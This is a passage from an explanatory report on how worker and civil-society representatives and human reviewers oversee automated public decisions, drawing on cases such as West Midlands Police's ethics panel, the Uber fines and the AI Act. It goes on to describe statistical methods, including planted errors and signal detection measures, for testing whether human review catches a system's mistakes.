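West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had an ethics committee for its data projects since 2019. The committee was set up to advise the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, 2019). Its members include academics, lay people, and representatives of the police and the commissioner. It can only advise, and has no budget or powers of its own (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, 2024).

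The committee, now called a panel, has had more visible results from its advice than the exam advisers did. The table gives three examples from the panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

| Project | The panel's concern or advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers non-emergency calls | Callers might think it was a person, or be unable to use it | Police told callers it was a bot and let them ask for a human |
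| Software that searches video evidence | Use it only for serious crimes | The advice contributed to the policy on its use |
| Model that predicts serious harm after stalking or harassment | It might make many errors and amount to predictive policing | The panel asked to see it again after further development |

The chatbot is the clearest success, but it answers phone calls and doesn't assess people. The stalking model comes closest to an automated decision about a person, and the panel's report doesn't describe any changes to it. The evidence of the panel's influence also comes from the panel itself.

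Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people and reviewed the committee's documents. They concluded that such a committee can improve police AI if it has a clear role, visible support from the chief constable, and genuine representation from the community. Members also need time to understand the technology, and operational officers need to explain how they will use its results. The last condition would matter in Teresa's city, where advisers might approve an accurate score without realising that caseworkers will have 50 seconds to check it.

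Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so the evaluation isn't independent. Kayser-Bril reported in *An English police force created its own ethics committee* that critics doubted the committee was a strong enough counterweight to the police. But the committee publishes most of its papers, so outsiders can at least compare its advice with what the police later do.

### Monitoring travellers' applications and police software

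ETIAS is the EU's system for screening travellers who don't need a visa. Software compares each application with security databases and with rules meant to identify risky travellers, and officials examine the matches. In 2025 the EU scheduled the system's launch for the last quarter of 2026.

A Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises on ETIAS. Frontex, the EU border agency that runs the system's central unit, lists the board's five seats in *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*. Four of them belong to the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) and Frontex's own fundamental rights officer.

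The fifth seat is for Frontex's Consultative Forum, which includes charities and other non-governmental groups. But an official from the Council of Europe holds it, and his alternate works for the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency. The board therefore has expertise in rights and data protection, but no member from a migrants' association or a campaigning charity.

The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board regularly appraises the system and makes recommendations to the Screening Board, on which national authorities and Europol sit, but it can't block a screening rule. eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* dates its first annual report to August 2024. In April 2026, according to FRA, members discussed how to evaluate the screening rules before and after their introduction. With ETIAS launching so late in 2026, members have had little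 or no live screening to monitor, so their work so far has been closer to advising before the system is used than to monitoring it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has a Fundamental Rights Officer on its staff. Europol's regulation, as amended in 2022, lets the officer advise on any of the agency's activities as long as the advice doesn't impede or delay them, which rules out even a suspensive veto. A separate Fundamental Rights Advisory Forum gives advice too.

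In 2026 Kristian Vigenin, a member of the European Parliament, asked the officer whether he had the resources and powers to ensure effective human oversight of AI. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that Europol consults the officer before it develops or buys AI tools. But the officer acknowledged that genuine human oversight was becoming harder to ensure, and that there was still no framework for assessing effects on fundamental rights. When Vigenin asked the forum's chair whether Europol followed his recommendations, the chair stressed the need for trust, transparency and cooperation. The report of his answer mentions no recommendation that Europol had carried out.

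The officer's remark is a warning rather than a measurement, but the officer gives an opinion on the tools before Europol acquires them. An outside group would rarely get such early access, but it could publish its objections without worrying about an employer. A city that wants both advantages could give a tenants' adviser the same early access as its own rights officer.

### What the Platform Work Directive gives worker representatives

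The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that use apps to organise work such as driving and food delivery. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 sets an approval rule, under which a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must also protect the people who oversee their software from dismissal or discipline for overriding it.

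Worker representatives get several rights to monitor the software, but no veto:

- The platform must tell them which automated systems it uses and how those systems affect working conditions.
- It must consult employees' representatives before it introduces such a system or changes it substantially. An expert of their choice can help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.
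- At least every two years, it must involve representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must act, which may mean changing the system or ending its use.
- Representatives can ask for a review of a decision on a worker's behalf, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

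These rights avoid some of the weaknesses seen in Amsterdam and at Ofqual. Representatives hear about a system early, can pay for advice, and can raise the system again after it has been running for a while. But the platform can still launch the software over their objections, whereas a German works council can often take the matter to a conciliation committee.

Representatives of self-employed workers can obtain information and request reviews where personal data are concerned, but they don't have the same right to consultation as employees' representatives. The directive is so new that we don't yet know whether platforms will treat its requirements as more than a formality.

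### The complaint against Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights association, complained about Uber to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them. The complaint, which the association expanded in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the automatic blocking of their accounts.

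Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator led the investigation with the CNIL's help. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three resulting fines, which total about €1.1 billion. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 for the automated decisions.

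The third fine concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included making detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The regulator found that no human had been involved in these decisions. Suspensions for suspected fraud were temporary, while low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. Either way, drivers immediately lost their income from the app.

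Uber rejects the decision and says it will appeal. It says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) instead reports that, according to Uber, the company no longer uses software alone to deactivate accounts permanently. That would imply that it once did, though the difference may only be in the newspaper's wording.

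Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure covers only one year, while the case, according to Sterling, covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. It also leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the software affected.

The drivers still need to file a separate claim for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn large fines, so the final fine may be much lower.

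Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. The complaint may have encouraged these changes, but the fine doesn't prove that or show how carefully reviewers read each case.

### What civil-society groups won in the AI Act

A group can complain successfully only if the law imposes a duty the group can invoke and provides a body to hear the complaint. In November 2021, European Digital Rights, a network of campaigning organisations, and more than a hundred other groups called for the EU's AI Act to include both. They wanted deployers of high-risk systems to have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and publish the results. They also wanted public-interest organisations to be able to complain to national regulators in their own name.

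The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have met much of the first demand. It would have required most deployers to consult representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. Governments then negotiated a narrower law with the Parliament.

| What campaigners sought | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| Impact assessments by all deployers of high-risk systems | Assessments by public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
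| A role for affected groups | A suggestion in the preamble that deployers could involve them |
| Published assessments | Notice to the regulator, and a summary in an EU database for public bodies, with police and migration entries hidden from the public |
| A right for organisations to complain | Any person or organisation may complain to the regulator that supervises AI systems |

Article 27, on impact assessments, would cover Teresa's city when the duties for listed uses start in December 2027. The city would have to describe the groups its software could harm, the risks to them, its human oversight, and what it would do if something went wrong. It wouldn't have to consult a tenants' association. A private delivery company that rates its drivers wouldn't have to do the assessment, although data protection law may require a different one. But employers must tell workers and their representatives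 before using a high-risk system at work.

The right to complain in Article 85 of the AI Act is closer to what the campaigners wanted. A welfare charity can complain without first finding a tenant willing to be named. But the Act only requires regulators to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. Under the GDPR, a person who complains can go to court if the regulator doesn't tell her about its progress or the outcome within three months. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a regulator could leave a charity's complaint unanswered for much longer.

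### Comparing cost, speed and effect

These cases aren't a random sample, and nobody has tested the three roles against one another. They still differ enough to be useful to a designer.

| Role | Cost | Speed | Effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Members' time and some staff support | Weeks or months, usually before anyone is harmed | Changes to details, but no system stopped |
| Monitor | Continuing access to data and expert staff | Depends on how often the body meets and what it sees | Little to show yet |
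| Complainant | Legal and technical help, plus years of a regulator's work | Six years for Uber's largest fine | Heavy penalties, but no automatic compensation |

The delay matters most where the software makes the same mistake every month. In Teresa's city, late wages cause 160 wrongful suspensions a month. An adviser who persuades the city to fix this before launch prevents all of them. If a monitor discovers the problem after three months, 480 tenants have already wrongly lost their benefit. If the city waits six years for a regulator's ruling, the number is 11,520.

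Advice therefore achieves the most for the effort when the deployer accepts it, and nearly nothing when the deployer doesn't. Teresa's city could make advice harder to ignore by answering every recommendation in writing and publishing the recommendations with its answers. If the advisers ask the city to stop a project, the elected council should have to debate the request before the launch.

For monitoring, the tenants' representatives would need monthly figures on overrides and their causes, and a random sample of files with the names removed. They would learn more from a list of forty overrides for double wages than from a general assurance that caseworkers review the software's decisions.

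A complaint is still necessary if the city ignores them. The association should ask the regulator for a temporary measure at the start as well as a fine at the end. The GDPR lets regulators restrict or ban the use of personal data while they investigate, which could stop the payroll comparison years before a final ruling.

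## Testing whether a veto works

Tenants' representatives can't judge from monthly override figures how well reviewers spot wrong decisions, because overriding decisions at random can produce the same rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspensions are wrong and reviewers override 40, an override rate of 4%. If every override is right, the detection rate is 80%. If reviewers chose the 40 at random, they would catch about two errors, a detection rate of 4%, and undo about 38 correct decisions.

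Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because staff could meet it by overriding decisions at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

Reviewers' opinions of their own work are no substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking the work of an AI coding agent, distinguishes how careful and successful participants thought they were, what they visibly did to check, and whether they fixed a defect the researchers had hidden. A caseworker could feel thorough, open every document in Teresa's file and still miss the late wages.

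### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure d, the detection rate, is to mix files with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose the city plants 200 wrongful suspensions over a year and reviewers override 60 of them. The estimated detection rate is 30%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be almost 13 points.

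The city should spread the 200 planted files over a year. Adding them all to one month's 1,000 reviews would raise the share of wrong suspensions from 5% to 21%, and reviewers would soon become suspicious. Over a year's 12,000 reviews, the share would rise only to about 6.6%. The city also needs to plant some correct suspensions, including some where the tenant tells a convincing but untrue story, to measure the false-override rate, f.

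Airports already test security officers with planted fakes. Threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the officer then learns whether she spotted the fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again, under EU rules. At the airport studied, officers caught 88% of the fakes.

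The officers may perform worse than that figure suggests, because some fakes are easy to recognise. When 51 officers rated a sample of the images, 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto a bag.

Reviewers could also recognize a planted benefits file, for instance if nobody answers the employer's phone. The city should copy closed cases, change the names, and have a tester pose as the hotel's payroll office. Reviewers should know that the city plants files, but not which ones. The city must also keep the result from reaching a real tenant's account.

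Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers added displays with a known target and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it.

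If the city plants only double wage payments, its reviewers will get better at spotting double wage payments, and the test will overstate how well they spot other errors. The city should plant several kinds of error and regularly introduce a new one. This makes the results for each kind less precise, since 200 errors split evenly among four kinds leave only 50 of each.

### Telling ability from readiness to override

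Even an accurate d can mislead, because a reviewer can raise it simply by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, from which Langer and colleagues take their distinction between sensitivity and response bias, measures the two separately. The usual formulas, with response bias expressed as a threshold, are

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

threshold = −½ × (z(d) + z(f))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 98% becomes about 2 and 2% becomes about −2. A reviewer with a higher threshold wants more evidence before she overrides. The table applies the formulas to three invented reviewers and to someone who decides by drawing lots.

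| Reviewer | d | f | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| Ben | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Carla | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Drawing lots | 4% | 4% | 0 | 1.75 |

Ben catches more errors than Anna because he needs less evidence to override, not because he is better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. Carla is better at that than both of them. If Anna holds back because she fears blame, the city can lower her threshold by protecting her from it. To bring Anna and Ben up to Carla's sensitivity, the city probably has to give them better documents, more time or more training.

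The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 1,000 files with 50 errors, Anna misses 30 and undoes 19 correct suspensions, so 49 people get the wrong result. Ben's total is 77. But if a wrongful suspension does 100 units of harm and an overpayment 20, as assumed earlier, Ben's overrides prevent a net 1,860 units of harm and Anna's only 1,620. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models the same choice using accuracy alone, concludes that people should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. The city's software may well be more accurate than Ben, but he is right to override it more often than that rule suggests, because its errors do five times as much harm as his.

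Software design can also move the threshold unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require. A city that redesigns its review screen should therefore recalculate both numbers.

### Checking real decisions

The city can measure how much the software influences reviewers by hiding the software's score in a random half of the planted files. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 errors when they see the score and 50 of 100 when they don't. The difference is 20 percentage points, give or take 13, so showing the score probably makes them worse at catching errors.

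Planted files contain only the errors somebody thought of. To find the others, the city should have a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of the decisions the first reviewer accepted, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The second reviewer needs the payslips and time to ring employers, or she will miss the same errors.

Suppose reviewers overrode 40 of 1,000 suspensions, and a full check shows that 20 of those overrides were right. The city then re-examines a fifth of the 960 accepted suspensions, or 192, and finds six errors. That suggests the reviewers missed about 30 errors in all, so d is 20 of 50 wrong suspensions, or 40%, and f is 20 of 950 correct ones, or about 2%. Because the sample turned up only six errors, the reviewers could plausibly have missed anywhere from 13 to 60, which puts d between 25% and about 60%. A year of such samples would narrow the range considerably.

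Neither method shows whether reviews improve tenants' lives. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The best way to measure that is to review a random selection of cases and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. The city can't do this where the law entitles a tenant to a review, but it can where it has to ration reviews anyway. If 3,000 files are worth reviewing and there is time for only 1,000, a lottery among files with similar stakes is also a fair way to choose.

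Suppose 8% of the reviewed tenants later fall behind on their rent, compared with 11% of the others. The lower rate is not enough to show that the veto works, because a reviewer who restored every benefit without reading a file would also reduce arrears. The city also has to count overpayments in both groups.

Appeals take less work to track, but their number is a poor measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. It recommends also checking how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes, how often appeals lead to corrections, whether the same problem recurs, and whether a different person re-examines the case. Successful appeals are also a good source of errors to plant, since a reviewer has already missed each one.

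### The 2026 checklist

The EDPS turned many of these ideas into a checklist in May 2026. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, though any deployer could use it, and it does not test legal compliance.

The checklist recommends that managers periodically review indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. It also recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't harm anyone or make operators perform worse, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Operators should sometimes decide cases without the software. When the deployer updates the software, it should also reassess the oversight, because training on the old version may no longer apply.

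Deployers should also audit a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In Teresa's city, 10% of all 10,000 monthly decisions would be 1,000 files, which would take the reviewers the whole month to examine fully. Auditing 10% of the 1,000 reviewed decisions would take about 33 hours. The EDPS also warns in its 2025 paper that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people whose files aren't selected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low.

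When two or more reviewers independently check high-stakes decisions, the checklist includes a record of how often they agree. A high agreement rate can be misleading, because two reviewers who each override 4% of files at random would agree on about 92% of them.

The city could also test operators' stop-the-line authority, another item on the checklist, by planting forty double wage payments in a week and seeing whether anyone reports the pattern and how long a manager takes to respond.

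The EDPS rule against using a system that needs frequent human intervention also stops a deployer from presenting a high override rate as proof of good oversight when the cause may be bad software. But the checklist doesn't define "frequent", and it sets no minimum detection rate, so a deployer could satisfy the item on measuring errors even if its reviewers catch only a tenth of them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

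All of these calculations assume that someone can tell which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this is often impossible. In court cases, for example, the only way to judge whether a ruling was correct is through another legal procedure, whose result can't be checked against an independent answer either.

They also discuss a hiring example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the software invites four men and three women to interview. The company that built the software has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the software fails the company's test. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different standard from either. The numbers are also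 so small that one more invitation to a woman would have raised the ratio to 100%.

It is also hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough evidence, and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They think the practical solution, for now, is to have experts examine the records, including time stamps that may reveal inattention.

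The objection is weaker for Teresa, because the benefit rules and her payslips determine what she is owed. It is stronger when the city has to decide whether two tenants who share a flat are living as a couple, because two careful reviewers could disagree without either being obviously wrong.

Even then, the city can measure several things:

- **Consistency.** It can give the same file to two reviewers separately and see whether they agree more often than chance would predict.
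- **Irrelevant details.** It can change only the tenant's name or nationality. If the decision changes, something is wrong, whatever the right answer was.
- **The software's influence.** It can show some reviewers a test file with a score of 95% and others the same file with a score of 20%. If the first group suspends far more often even when the documents are clear, reviewers are relying on the number. In doubtful cases, some influence is reasonable if the score is usually accurate.
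- **Procedure.** It can plant a file that contains another tenant's bank statement. Reviewers should notice this even if they disagree about what counts as a couple.

None of these tests proves that a decision is right, because reviewers who share a prejudice may be perfectly consistent. The city could get a provisional standard by having a panel of benefits lawyers and tenants' advisers agree on answers to a set of difficult files. If the panel can't agree on a file, the city should leave it out of d and f and treat the disagreement as a sign that the rules need to be clearer.

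### Measuring what representatives achieve

Advisory bodies and boards with a system veto rarely decide single cases, so d and f don't fit them. The city can instead record how many proposals were changed, delayed or stopped because of the representatives, and how often it gave a specific reason for rejecting their advice.

Such counts can mislead in the same way as an override rate. Suppose the representatives make 20 recommendations in a year and the city adopts 15. Of those 15, 14 might concern the wording of letters, while the five rejected might include a request to check payslips before every suspension. The record should therefore list changes that affect who loses a benefit separately from changes to presentation. Amsterdam's Participation Council got some facts removed from the Smart Check score, but the city rejected its request to stop the experiment.

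A board that never blocks anything may be useless, or it may be so effective that departments fix their plans before submitting them. Comparing first drafts with final versions would help distinguish these cases, as would reviewing rejected advice a year later. If the representatives warned about late wages and the city then had to reverse 160 suspensions a month, the warning was right. Blocking a system that worked well elsewhere should count against them.

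The reasons the city gives for its decisions also need checking. It could write "We considered your advice carefully" in response to any recommendation, so the sentence isn't evidence that it did. In a useful reply, the city would state which evidence it relied on and what would change its decision.

### Should the law require a test?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter's *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) called for mandatory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. The tests would check whether people can judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version would compare the results of human oversight with those the software would have produced alone. Where possible, the tests would also include feedback on past decisions. Walter cites an experiment in which an explanation helped more people recognise a biased algorithm but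 didn't improve their decisions on average, while feedback improved both. Green and Chen's result was less encouraging, so a city should test its own form of feedback before relying on it.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass.

The final Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't prescribe such a trial. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company can't meet this requirement merely by warning users about automation bias, because the law sets effectiveness as the standard. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research.

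In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain why regulators may prefer checklists to experiments. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended training. Experiments need specialists, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and they may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change. Small companies would find experiments hardest to run. But without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

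The time required is a weak reason for a large deployer to skip this test. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 200 planted errors takes about 67 hours, less than 2% of the reviewers' annual working time in Teresa's city. Preparing the files would add to that, but the city could reuse many of them. In *Human review*, the UK's ICO already expects organisations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerances, and it suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option.

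The two proposals from the AI Act debate differ on what should follow a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm or that makes decisions worse. Under the opinion piece's proposal, a system would stay out of use in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. Removing a useless reviewer makes sense if the software is safe without her and the law doesn't require her. But if the software was allowed because of the reviewer, removing her leaves tenants with no protection.

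The city should set the pass mark before it sees the results. With 5% of suspensions wrong, an f of 2% and the costs assumed earlier, reviewing randomly chosen files does more good than harm only if d is above about 28%. The result of 30%, plus or minus 6 points, is therefore inconclusive. The city would need about 1,400 planted errors to be confident that a rate of 30% was above the mark, so it would do better to improve the reviews and then test again.

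After a clear failure, the city should stop new suspensions based on the software alone and have caseworkers decide the most urgent cases from the documents. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing in advance how long it will last. If reviewers did badly only when they saw the score, the city can hide it. If they did badly either way, they need better evidence or more time. The city should publish each test's results before the council's yearly vote on the software. If a second test fails, the council should judge the software as if nobody were checking it.
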